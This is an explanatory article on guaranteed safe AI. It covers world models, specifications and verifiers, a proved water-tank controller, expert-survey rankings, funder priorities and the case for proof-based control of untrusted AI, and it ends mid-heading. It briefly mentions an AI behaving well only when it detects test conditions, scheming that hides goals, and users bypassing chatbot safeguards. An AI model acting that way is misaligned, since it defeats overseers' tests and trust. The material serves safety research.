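# Why funders and researchers rank provable AI safety so differently

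## What guaranteed safe AI promises and what a ranking compares

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for deploying powerful AI systems only with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a stated safety requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and gave a common structure to several research agendas that had developed separately. Its 17 authors include David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group wants guarantees because testing can find failures but cannot rule them out.

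Some researchers and funders consider guaranteed safe AI one of the most promising approaches to AI safety, while others consider it marginal. They disagree partly about mathematics and engineering, and partly about what to compare when ranking lines of research.

### The three parts of the guarantee

A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is the procedure that produces or checks the evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. A world model is needed because most of what people fear from AI happens outside the computer. Without one, an engineer can prove only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, such as that it never prints a password. Proving a claim about injury or damage also requires a description of how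 those outputs affect the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues set a condition for each part. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative assurance, which may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should err towards including too many possibilities. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more, is called a sound over-approximation, and anything an engineer proves safe in it is also safe in reality.

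In the formal version, a policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because modellers often cannot say which distribution is right. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m). The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a range that people have agreed to permit. The guarantee therefore applies only to the policy and world model together.

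### A tank, followed through

In *HyPLC*, Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019) worked on a water-treatment testbed in which a small industrial computer, the controller, opens and shuts valves so that tanks neither overflow nor run dry. The example here covers only the first tank and its upper limit. Let x be the water level, f the inflow (measured as the rise in level per second), V the valve (1 for open, 0 for shut), H the level the water must not pass, and ε the time between the controller's decisions, which is one second in the testbed's code.

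In the world model, the level rises at a rate of at most V·f between decisions, and at each decision the inflow may jump to any non-negative value, because nobody controls the raw water source. The specification is x ≤ H at all times. The claim to prove is that if the tank starts within its limits, x ≤ H still holds after any number of rounds of control followed by physics.

The original controller shut the valve once the water reached a trigger level, which engineers had set by experiment somewhat below H. Garcia and colleagues translated this code into KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computation with physical motion, and found that the controller was unsafe because the water could pass H between checks. In an invented example, H is 1,000 mm, the trigger is 800 mm and the level is 799 mm, so the valve stays open. If the water is rising at 300 mm a second, it reaches 1,099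 mm by the next check one second later.

Their repaired controller shuts the valve whenever f > (H − x)/ε. To prove that this keeps the level at or below H, suppose the level is x₀ ≤ H at a decision. If the valve is shut, the level cannot rise before the next decision. If it is open, the rule ensures that f ≤ (H − x₀)/ε, so after any time t ≤ ε the level is at most x₀ + f·t ≤ x₀ + (H − x₀) = H. Either way, the next round also starts at or below H, so the same argument applies to every later round.

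A proof certificate for the tank would be this argument written out in steps so small that a simple program can confirm each one. It would establish that the water in the modelled tank stays below H for every inflow the model allows, including untested ones. Applying that result to a real tank requires further assumptions. The sensors must read the level and the inflow correctly, the valve must shut at once, and the controller must never take longer than ε. The inflow must stay constant between decisions, because the model doesn't let it change then. Garcia and colleagues also assume that the controller's numbers behave like exact real numbers, which floating-point numbers do not quite do. Finally, the water level must be the right thing to worry about.

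They then compared the repaired controller with four days of recorded plant data, divided into about 40,000 instances of roughly ten control cycles each. The recorded valve and pump commands differed from the repaired controller's in 238 instances and from the original code's in 439. Most of the differences occurred at start-up or near the switching thresholds. They don't refute the proof, because the plant was not running the repaired code, but the proof covers only a plant that carries out the proved controller's commands.

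Suppose an engineer replaces the controller's ordinary code with a neural network that nobody can read. The proof still yields a test for each decision. The network may open the valve only if f ≤ (H − x)/ε. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this technique to a car, with a monitor that compares the values before and after each decision and treats the network as a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise leave open how developers produce the AI system, provided that the verifier can approve the system or its outputs. They also ask for a trustworthy backup, because switching a controller off can be dangerous. For example, shutting the inlet prevents an overflow, but the tank drains if the pump keeps running.

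Monitors can also check the model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes them as a way to carry a safety proof from a model to a running machine, along with methods that steer the machine back when it leaves the well-modelled region. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify the guarantee from a model that is only probably right. If the model errs with probability at most δ at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With one-second steps and a δ of one in a million, this bound is about 92% over a day and 55% over a week. Over a year it is so close to zero that the guarantee is vacuous, meaning true but too loose to be informative.

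### Why a small program can check a large proof

Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes an early use of this difference, proof-carrying code, in which a compiler delivers a program with a certificate that the recipient can check without trusting the compiler. Similarly, an untrusted AI system can be used to search for proofs. In *Whiel* (2026), a platform for verifying programs, certification starts only after the search has ended. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the core of the proof assistant Lean and the accuracy of the formal definitions, but not the search.

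*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives a concrete example of a certificate. The Linux kernel accepts small programs from users only if it can establish that they are safe. In the paper's example, a program writes s bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then up to 800 − s bytes straight after them, so it can never pass byte 800. The kernel's own analysis bounds the start and the length of the second write separately, each between 0 and 800, so it cannot rule out a write that ends at byte 1,600 and rejects a safe program. The user supplies a certificate of 33 steps and 852 bytes to prove that the second write stays within the buffer.

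The guarantee then depends on the checker being correct. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker. The kernel checker that Cai and colleagues set out to formalise had about 5,000 lines, and they found 13 bugs in it. It left some steps unchecked, used some unsound rules, and could accept unsafe programs that came with forged certificates. They built a replacement with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness. Its users must still trust the part of the kernel that states the problem, the formal account of the arithmetic, and the C compiler, among other things. The bugs could be fixed, so they are evidence of how much work a trustworthy checker takes more than an objection to the principle of relying on one.

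### From no guarantee to a full proof

The tank is a favourable case. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale, by how much safety an approach to it would give if it succeeded, and they do not require every part to be as strong as in the tank example.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions sit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
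| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, with tests against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates with random variation |
| 4 | Formally proved abstraction of physical law | Logic at the top, neural components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
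| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all of them human-audited | The same search, using internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6, steered towards likely failures |
| 8 | | | Known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including formal proof |
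| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the proof checker. Levels are not comparable across columns, and one system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The repaired tank controller has a specification at level 3 and a verifier at level 9. Its world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers build by hand to reach level 4 or 5, which looks generous here, since Garcia and colleagues wrote down the equation for the water level without deriving it formally from physics. The weakest part limits the whole guarantee, so even a flawless proof about a black-box simulator proves facts only about the simulator,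 not about the real system.

The applications differ just as much. Among the same paper's examples, translating a program into another language needs a specification that the two versions behave alike and a model of the permitted inputs. Stabilising the climate needs a model of the climate under various interventions and of the ecosystems that depend on it. Both count as guaranteed safe AI, and someone thinking of the first will rate the field differently from someone thinking of the second.

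### Cruxes and marginal value

On the forum LessWrong, Bensinger, Raemon and gjm define a crux for a belief as a second belief that, if it changed, would greatly change the first. For "it's raining", one crux might be that water is visibly falling from the sky. The concept separates the objections people voice from the ones their views depend on. A researcher may complain that proofs about neural networks are slow to produce, yet still rank provable safety low after hearing that they have become fast, because her crux is that nobody can define harm.

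A ranking also depends on whether it concerns a whole field or the next grant. Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or labour. *EA Concept* gives the standard illustration that water is worth far more than diamonds on average, but one more diamond is worth more than one more glass of water. The distinction usually matters because each further unit of resources tends to achieve less than the one before, as EA Forum's *Thinking at the margin* explains. But as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out, diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that the next dollar does more good in a small field, and a field may be small because even its first dollar achieved little. Some rankings combine the two measures. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, multiplied the importance of resolving a whole area by the progress that a further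 $10 million over two years would bring.

### Six terms multiplied

The formula below is this reference's own way of locating disagreements, not a published method. It resembles the approach of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which multiplies three factors to value work on a problem. *Against neglectedness* criticises how 80,000 Hours defines two of those factors.

value = chance that safety needs the guarantee × chance that someone can specify the harm × chance that the bound is informative × chance that it arrives in time × share of the risk it covers × chance that developers adopt it

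The value is a fraction of the total risk. Safety "needs" the guarantee if methods that take fewer resources would not have prevented the harm, and the guarantee arrives "in time" if it is ready before the systems it is meant to govern.

Suppose an optimist puts each of the six terms at 0.8 and a sceptic puts each at 0.4. A factor of two on each term is a mild disagreement on questions this uncertain, but the optimist's product is about 0.26 and the sceptic's about 0.004, a ratio of 2⁶, or 64. One can therefore call the field a top bet and the other call it negligible without either holding an extreme view. If the optimist is instead twice as hopeful as the sceptic on three terms and half as hopeful on the other three, their products are equal, so they can give the field the same ranking while disagreeing on every term.

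The same arithmetic gives the marginal value of a grant. Suppose a grant would raise the chance of arriving in time by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1 for the optimist and from 0.4 to 0.5 for the sceptic. Each product also rises by a quarter, which reduces risk by about 6.6 percentage points on the optimist's estimates and 0.1 on the sceptic's. Although they agree on the proportional increase in the chance of arriving in time, their estimates of the grant's value differ 64-fold because the other five terms multiply the gain.

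The terms are not independent, so each should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come out well. The correction can be large. If the sceptic's five chances all depended on one underlying fact, so that all succeeded or all failed, the answer would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, about 39 times the product calculated by treating them as independent. AI systems that are good at formal mathematics could create this kind of dependence, since they would make bounds both tighter and available sooner. Scope has the opposite effect. A specification that covers more of the risk is harder to write, needs a larger world model and takes longer to verify, so covering more risk lowers the other chances. An estimate therefore means little unless its author specifies which guarantee it is for, such as one for a valve on a tank or one for a general assistant used throughout the economy.

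## How surveys and funders rank it

The most direct comparison of provable safety with other lines of research is a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical work on reliable and secure AI. Three of those areas overlap with guaranteed safe AI. They ranked 45th, 54th and 72nd among the 76 areas that drew enough answers to rank, and raters disagreed more about the one in 45th place than about any other. Funders also disagree. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has built a £59 million programme around provable safety, while the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy did not include it in the list of 21 research areas it published in 2025.

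### The two questions

O'Brien and colleagues, three of whom worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, invited 470 researchers to take their survey in December 2024. They invited another 45 in February 2025, after some fields had drawn few answers. Of these 515 people, 53 rated at least one area before the survey closed in March 2025, and most of the 53 came from machine learning or computer science. The team had found its invitees mainly by choosing papers to illustrate each area and looking up their first authors.

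Each respondent picked one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise. For every area in those categories, they read a short description and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area" and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges. Respondents could also answer "I don't know" or skip an area.

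The team averaged the ratings for each area and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. It dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. The 53 people made 546 assessments, or about five per area.

### What the raters were judging

Provable safety shared a category with more abstract work on rational agency. All six of its areas finished in the lower half of the ranking.

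| Rank of 76 | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 71 | Causal incentives | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 10 |
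| 72 | Control theory applications in AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 10–11 |

"Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" is the closest match to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Its description covered systems designed to support formal verification, such as world models for safe planning and guaranteed safe AI with "Bayesian oracles", which estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. It also stressed simple and transparent designs, so a rater who liked those but doubted world models had to give both a single rating.

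"Formal verification of AI systems" meant proving that AI models and algorithms meet set criteria, including resilience to inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model fail. That mostly means proving things about the network itself. The water-tank example doesn't require such proofs, because the proof covers the controller's rule and a monitor checks each command from the network. A researcher could therefore give this area the lowest mark because they think proofs about large networks are hopeless, and still favour guaranteed safe AI.

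The tank itself would have fallen under control theory, which the survey described in terms of controllers and feedback mechanisms for AI in physical surroundings. This area had the third-lowest tractability rating of the 76. O'Brien and colleagues published no reasons for individual ratings, but they designed the survey mainly with large language models in mind, and raters thinking about chatbots and software agents may have seen little use for methods that steer machines.

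No area covered AI systems that write software or controllers and supply proofs with them. The closest was probably "Weight security and key management", which is about protecting a model's stored parameters and whose description included formal verification of cryptographic key handling. It ranked 31st, with an importance score of 4.50 from four raters.

### Twelve raters in two camps

Variance measures how widely ratings spread around their average. It is zero when everyone gives the same mark, and with twelve raters its maximum is about 4.4, when half choose 1 and half choose 5. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" had a variance of 2.63 on importance and 2.97 on tractability. The mean of the two, 2.80, was the highest for any area. Only the analysis of features and circuits inside neural networks had a higher variance on importance alone (2.95, from seven raters).

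These averages and variances nearly determine how many people gave each rating, because few sets of twelve whole-number ratings share both. A tractability average of 3.33 means the ratings add up to 40, and a variance of 2.97 means their squares add up to 166. The only set of ratings that fits both totals is five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. On importance, the ratings add up to 47 and their squares to 213, so either seven people gave a 5, two a 4, one a 2 and two a 1, or eight gave a 5, three a 2 and one a 1.

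Of the twelve raters, seven or eight strongly agreed that the area was important, at most two mildly agreed, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral. The average of 3.92 therefore doesn't mean that most raters mildly agreed. All twelve had chosen a category with "provable safety" in its title as a field they knew, so even specialists disagree about whether the field is a top bet or marginal. The published figures don't show whether the same people gave low marks on both questions.

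Raters disagreed less about "Formal verification of AI systems", which is not among the ten most disputed areas. The tenth had a combined variance of 1.81. Raters largely agreed about work on detecting hidden capabilities in AI models, which ranked sixth. Sixteen people rated it, with variances of only 0.38 and 0.20.

### What samples this small can show

If one of the three people who gave "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" a 1 on tractability had given it a 5, its score would have risen from 13.06 to 14.36 and its rank from 45th to 32nd. The standard error of its score, which estimates how far a random sample's result typically falls from the whole population's, is about 2.5 points if the errors in the two averages are independent. With every other score unchanged, a score 2.5 points higher would have put the area 24th, and one 2.5 points lower would have put it 61st. The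 gap between 45th and 54th place is 1.26 points, about half the standard error.

Even this calculation overstates how reliable the data are, since it treats the raters as a random sample. Nine in ten of the people invited did not take part, and those who did chose which categories to rate. Each category therefore had its own panel, and a generous panel would raise the score of every area it rated. All six areas concerned with interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 18, based on ratings from at most seven people. The results don't show how much of that is due to the subject and how much to the raters. The top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities as models grow, got its perfect importance score from three people. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional and advise readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

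Twelve people are still enough to show that strong support and strong opposition both exist among researchers who know the field. Large gaps between scores are also informative, such as the gap between 21.25 for the top area and 4.67 for the last, the mathematics of training. But the survey can't show that researchers in general think formal verification is slightly less promising than, for example, decision theory, which scored 0.04 higher.

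### How the $10 million test counts against long programmes

"Formal verification of AI systems" would rank 43rd on importance alone and tie for 61st on tractability alone. Its low overall rank therefore comes more from doubts about what $10 million could achieve in two years than from doubts about whether success would matter.

Suppose a researcher believes that provable safety would greatly reduce the risk, but only after a decade of work costing several hundred million dollars. She gives it a 5 for importance, but she may give it only a 2 for whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable advances. The product, 10, would rank 64th of 76, though she might want a government to make the field its largest investment. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term approaches that need more than $10 million. They chose those definitions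 to measure the marginal value of near-term contributions, not of "grand-challenge" bets.

The question is reasonable, because many funders have about that much to spend and want to know where it would do the most good. It concerns measurable progress within two years, not completion. Five of the twelve raters strongly agreed that work on verifiable architectures would make such progress. The question most disadvantages research that yields nothing usable until most of its parts are in place, and specialists disagree about whether guaranteed safe AI is that kind of research.

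O'Brien and colleagues made a separate list of important areas that need longer or larger programmes, limited to those with an importance of at least 4.0. Formal verification, at 3.82, was left off. The gap between its importance and its tractability was 0.73, close to the 0.78 of the last area on the list. For funders with less than $10 million and a two-year horizon, they recommend evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and work on systems that interact.

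Raters can give the same score on the importance question to areas they expect to have very different effects. A rater who expects an area to remove a twentieth of the risk and one who expects it to remove half can both strongly agree that the reduction is "significant" and give it a 5. Likewise, the threshold of 100 deaths covers both an industrial accident and human extinction. People who call provable safety a top bet often mean that it could do many times more good than the alternatives, and raters can hardly express that on a scale whose highest mark is only five times its lowest.

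### What funders say they want

Unlike a survey, a funder's call for proposals shows what a small group of staff want to receive. They may have left an area out because they doubt its value, can't judge it, or have a remit that doesn't cover it.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is the clearest case of a funder treating the field as a top priority. The programme aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce software, control systems and models with quantitative guarantees. ARIA lists secure software and hardware, electricity grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design as areas for demonstrating the toolkit, though it has since focused more on tooling and cybersecurity. In a call open until 1 July 2026, ARIA asked what the most ambitious security-critical systems are that people can verify today. The call had one track for teams that build and verify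 components and another for adversarial evaluation.

ARIA placed the programme in an "opportunity space" called "Mathematics for Safe AI", so projects on, for example, monitoring chatbots did not compete with it for the same money. ARIA's decision is good evidence that a public agency found the case for provable safety strong enough to support at scale, but weaker evidence that the agency compared it with other approaches to AI safety and preferred it.

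Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, comes closer to a ranking in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research and sorted 21 research areas by its enthusiasm for them. It starred eight as favourites, marked three with a dagger to warn applicants of a high bar, and left ten unmarked. Most of the starred areas involve experiments on existing language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model break its developers' rules, or testing whether safeguards would hold if a model were trying to defeat them.

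None of the 21 areas asks for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The closest is the estimation of rare misbehaviour, a starred area and one of two under the heading "Trust from first principles". Under that heading, Open Philanthropy (2025) observes in its guide to the areas that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, not trial and error. In the guide's description, the researcher starts with a model and a formally specified distribution of inputs, then estimates the probability of an output too rare to turn up in random samples. This resembles a verifier's task because it yields a number for a precisely stated event. But the number is an estimate without a proved bound, and it covers only the model's outputs, not their effects on the world. Formal proofs do appear in the guide, under the study of small "toy" networks, where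 Open Philanthropy invites tests of whether a more detailed understanding of a network's mechanisms is related to the length of proofs about its behaviour.

A proposal for guaranteed safe AI would probably have had to enter under "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", one of the three areas with a dagger. Applicants had to explain how their agenda would prevent or avoid scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals until it can act on them. They also had to argue that its central problems were tractable, with some opportunity for feedback from the real world. Open Philanthropy preferred ideas with some chance of matching the computing efficiency of current language models, and wrote that the area had failed to make clear progress, especially on that point. It expected to consider grants of three or six months for applicants to plan a full proposal. It wrote that another area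 with a dagger, the design of more transparent architectures, had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

These remarks place provable safety low, but Open Philanthropy qualifies them. It says its list is biased towards areas its evaluators know and isn't meant to be a list of the most important ones. It also says it may lack the expertise to identify useful proposals in all three daggered areas. It expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas, though it gave priority to work within them. The absence of formal guarantees from the list therefore suggests that the staff didn't seek them out, which is a weaker judgement than finding them marginal. The list may also change. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a fellowship in which participants assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, and write sections of future calls after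 reviewing the literature and consulting outsiders.

*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, offered either up to $1 million or between $1 million and more than $5 million for projects lasting one to three years. Open Philanthropy had expected single projects to take six months to two years. Schmidt Sciences' stated subject, research that advances the "understanding, prediction, and control of risks from frontier AI systems", could include formal guarantees but does not single them out.

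### A list without an order

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities based on an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight drafted it and revised it after comments from the participants. Bengio and Russell, both co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sat on the committee, and Dalrymple is among the contributors.

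Provable safety appears in the result as "Guaranteed safety by design", one of six topics in building AI systems, and as "Quantitative and formal verification", one of four in checking them. The first covers converting what a network has learned into formally verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling large systems from small verified parts. The second includes proving that AI-written code and the measures that contain an AI system meet precise specifications. Raters in the 2025 survey could not score this work separately. A third passage, on controlling very capable systems, suggests using a non-agentic AI to estimate whether another system's proposed action would break a safety specification and block the action if the risk is too high, possibly with guaranteed limits on its error.

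Song and colleagues write that world models of the required kind are still hard to construct, and that current models and methods can't yet provide strong assurances of this sort about how frontier systems behave. They group topics by the stage at which each one helps, from assessing risk through development to control after deployment, without ranking them. Because the committee set out to record points of broad agreement, a researcher who considers provable safety marginal could accept its inclusion as readily as one who would fund it first.

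## The case for treating it as a top bet

Researchers who rank provable safety first tend to argue that passing tests shows only that the testers found no failure. An AI system more capable than its overseers may fail in situations they never tested. These researchers conclude that people need proofs, and that an untrusted AI can search for them because a simple program can check what it finds. Developers who distrust one another could also check each other's proofs, which would make it safer for each of them to hold back.

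*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research, makes most of this argument. In early 2024 ARIA built a programme on similar premises, set out in a thesis by Dalrymple. A few months later, Dalrymple and colleagues gave the argument a more general form. These writers agree more on the premises than on how strong a conclusion follows.

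### What tests leave out

ARIA compares two rules for deciding when to release a system. Under the usual rule, evaluators ask a model a finite set of questions and release it if at most p% of the answers are unsafe. Under the rule ARIA prefers, developers deploy a system only if the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most p% for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one odd phrasing passes the first rule if the set of questions doesn't contain that phrasing, but fails the second if the family contains it.

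The second rule gives worst-case assurance, a claim that holds for every situation in a stated class. Average-case assurance is a claim about how often failures occur across a distribution of situations. ARIA's rule mixes the two slightly, since it covers every starting condition but allows a small probability of failure from each.

Users also add to the untested situations by embedding models in programs that call them repeatedly, and no evaluator can try every such arrangement. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although its developer had evaluated it for several months. This is good evidence that long testing can miss failures, but it doesn't show that a proof was available instead, because nobody had a formal statement of what a chatbot must never say.

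The same group points out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the use of theory more than the need for proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow a quantitative safety case to rest on empirical as well as theoretical arguments. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wants the law to require tests but considers them insufficient. The main question is whether the worst harms call for worst-case assurance. Someone who thinks a well-measured failure rate is enough can accept all of these points and still rank provable safety low.

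### Failures that only a cleverer system would find

Testing gets harder when something is trying to make the system fail. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The AI system itself may notice features that occur only in tests and behave well only while those features are present. Dalrymple and colleagues say empirical methods struggle to rule this out.

Tegmark and Omohundro support this premise with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful AI might find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

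The step is easier to judge on a small machine. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could list every state it can reach and check each for safety. If all are safe, the list is a proof, and otherwise it contains a violation. But for 300 bits the list could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem therefore guarantees that every safe machine has a proof, but the proof may be too long to write down, so a machine that nobody has proved safe may still have no flaw.

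Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could be safe even if no one has written out the proof. But they argue that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. This is the better argument because it doesn't depend on every unproved system having a flaw.

Their remedy includes "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before a device carries it out. They apply the idea to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would reject any molecule without a proof of safety, computer chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and neither DNA synthesisers nor the drones meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof. An attacker would have to get past all of these checks. The argument depends on which threats pass through a device that can require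 a proof, and on whether anyone can formally define a "safe" molecule.

### Letting an untrusted AI do the hard part

Checking a proof is quick, but finding one is harder. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make the search manageable, partly by splitting proofs into pieces that can be found separately. If finding a proof of length 2n means searching 2²ⁿ candidates, finding two halves of length n separately means searching 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. With n = 20, that is about 2 million candidates instead of about 1.1 trillion. This requires knowing where to split the proof, and Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers already make such splits when they reason about a large program one component at a time.

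Safety then doesn't depend on knowing what the AI wants. In their plan, AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof checker, and people keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. However intelligent the AI is, it can't get a proof of a false theorem past a sound checker.

Dalrymple and colleagues add a way to limit the danger from the proof-finding AI itself. Its developers could train it only on mathematics and computer science and let it act only on a theorem prover, so that it would learn little about the outside world.

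Supporters disagree about what the proofs should cover. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful systems people deploy to be ordinary verified programs, because they think neural networks are needed for learning but not for running what has been learned. AI would write such a program directly, or other tools would extract it from a trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may have to reach human level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. ARIA's first plan instead kept the network and trained it to be easier to verify.

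This premise makes supporters hopeful that progress in AI will make proofs easier to produce, so that the technology creating the danger can also do the work of containing it. The case also depends on whether this happens soon enough, and on how much high-stakes work yields a checkable artifact, meaning an output such as code or a controller that a program can test against a formal statement.

### The gatekeeper as ARIA first planned it

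ARIA's first thesis turned the idea into an engineering plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Developers would adapt leading AI models to three jobs.

Models of roughly human-level ability would help experts write a mathematical model of the application and a quantitative specification, with people auditing every change. Training would reshape a powerful model, possibly a strongly superhuman one, into a controller that was easier to verify. Meanwhile, a second set of models would search for a proof that the controller met the specification. When the verifier found a situation in which the controller failed, it could be added to the training data. A formally verified checker would then examine the finished proof certificate, and people would decide whether to deploy the controller.

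One of ARIA's sample specifications allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI controller leads to harm for anyone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. A blackout injury that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the AI. But the limit covers only the chance of at least one such victim, so an outcome with one victim counts as much as an outcome with a million. The specification also requires a world model good enough to predict both what happens with the AI and what would have happened without it. Two of the main points of disagreement are whether people can write down the right harms and whether models can match reality this closely.

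ARIA also described a version that checks decisions as they happen. Before each action, a verifier must confirm that a simpler backup controller could very probably bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over. The check on the previous action has already shown that the backup can very probably recover, so the argument carries over from step to step, as in the water tank proof.

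Each of the programme's three parts was meant to answer an objection:

- Against the claim that nobody can specify real-world safety formally, ARIA planned a tool that experts without mathematical training could use to write models and specifications.
- Against the claim that provably safe AI would be uncompetitive, it planned a simulated controller with verified bounds that would outperform uncertified ones.
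- Against the claim that nobody would adopt such a system, it planned a working deployment.

ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) sought people to develop an organisation that would lead the machine-learning part. The agency wanted early applications with mechanisms scientists already understood and behaviour that would stay predictable despite small measurement errors. Those conditions make a demonstration more likely to succeed, but they exclude many of the settings in which people fear AI most.

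### Proofs that rivals can check

The last premise concerns competition between developers or countries. Dalrymple and colleagues compare proof certificates with the verification behind nuclear treaties, which lets each party confirm that the other isn't diverting its activities to military ends. ARIA's thesis illustrates the point with a simple game in which two players each choose either a safe design, which comes with guarantees but takes longer to produce benefits, or a mainstream one. Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident has a payoff of 1, and an accident has a payoff of 0.

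| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

ARIA assumed that a mainstream winner has an accident half the time, and that a safe player facing a mainstream rival wins the race 5% of the time. The 0.51 is 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 plus 0.05 × 0.65, where 0.65 is roughly what remains if the safe player wins.

Each player does best by matching the other's choice. Safe has the higher payoff if the rival chooses safe (0.66 against 0.51), and mainstream does if the rival chooses mainstream (0.28 against 0.08). Given these payoffs, a player should choose safe only if it thinks the rival is at least about 57% likely to do the same. A certificate that the rival can check is one way to provide that confidence.

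The result depends heavily on ARIA's assumptions. With its other figures unchanged, if the accident risk of mainstream AI falls below about 34%, a player gains by choosing mainstream even if its rival chooses the safe option, and no certificate can change that. The same happens if the period of restricted returns lasts more than about 17 years, rather than the ten ARIA assumes. ARIA took its 50% accident risk from a mathematical argument about which value expresses the least confidence either way, and did not present it as a forecast.

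A rival must also know that the certificate describes the system the other side is actually running. ARIA listed this as an open problem in its revised thesis of May 2026. The premise therefore depends on timing and on whether developers would adopt the scheme.

### How much the holders claim

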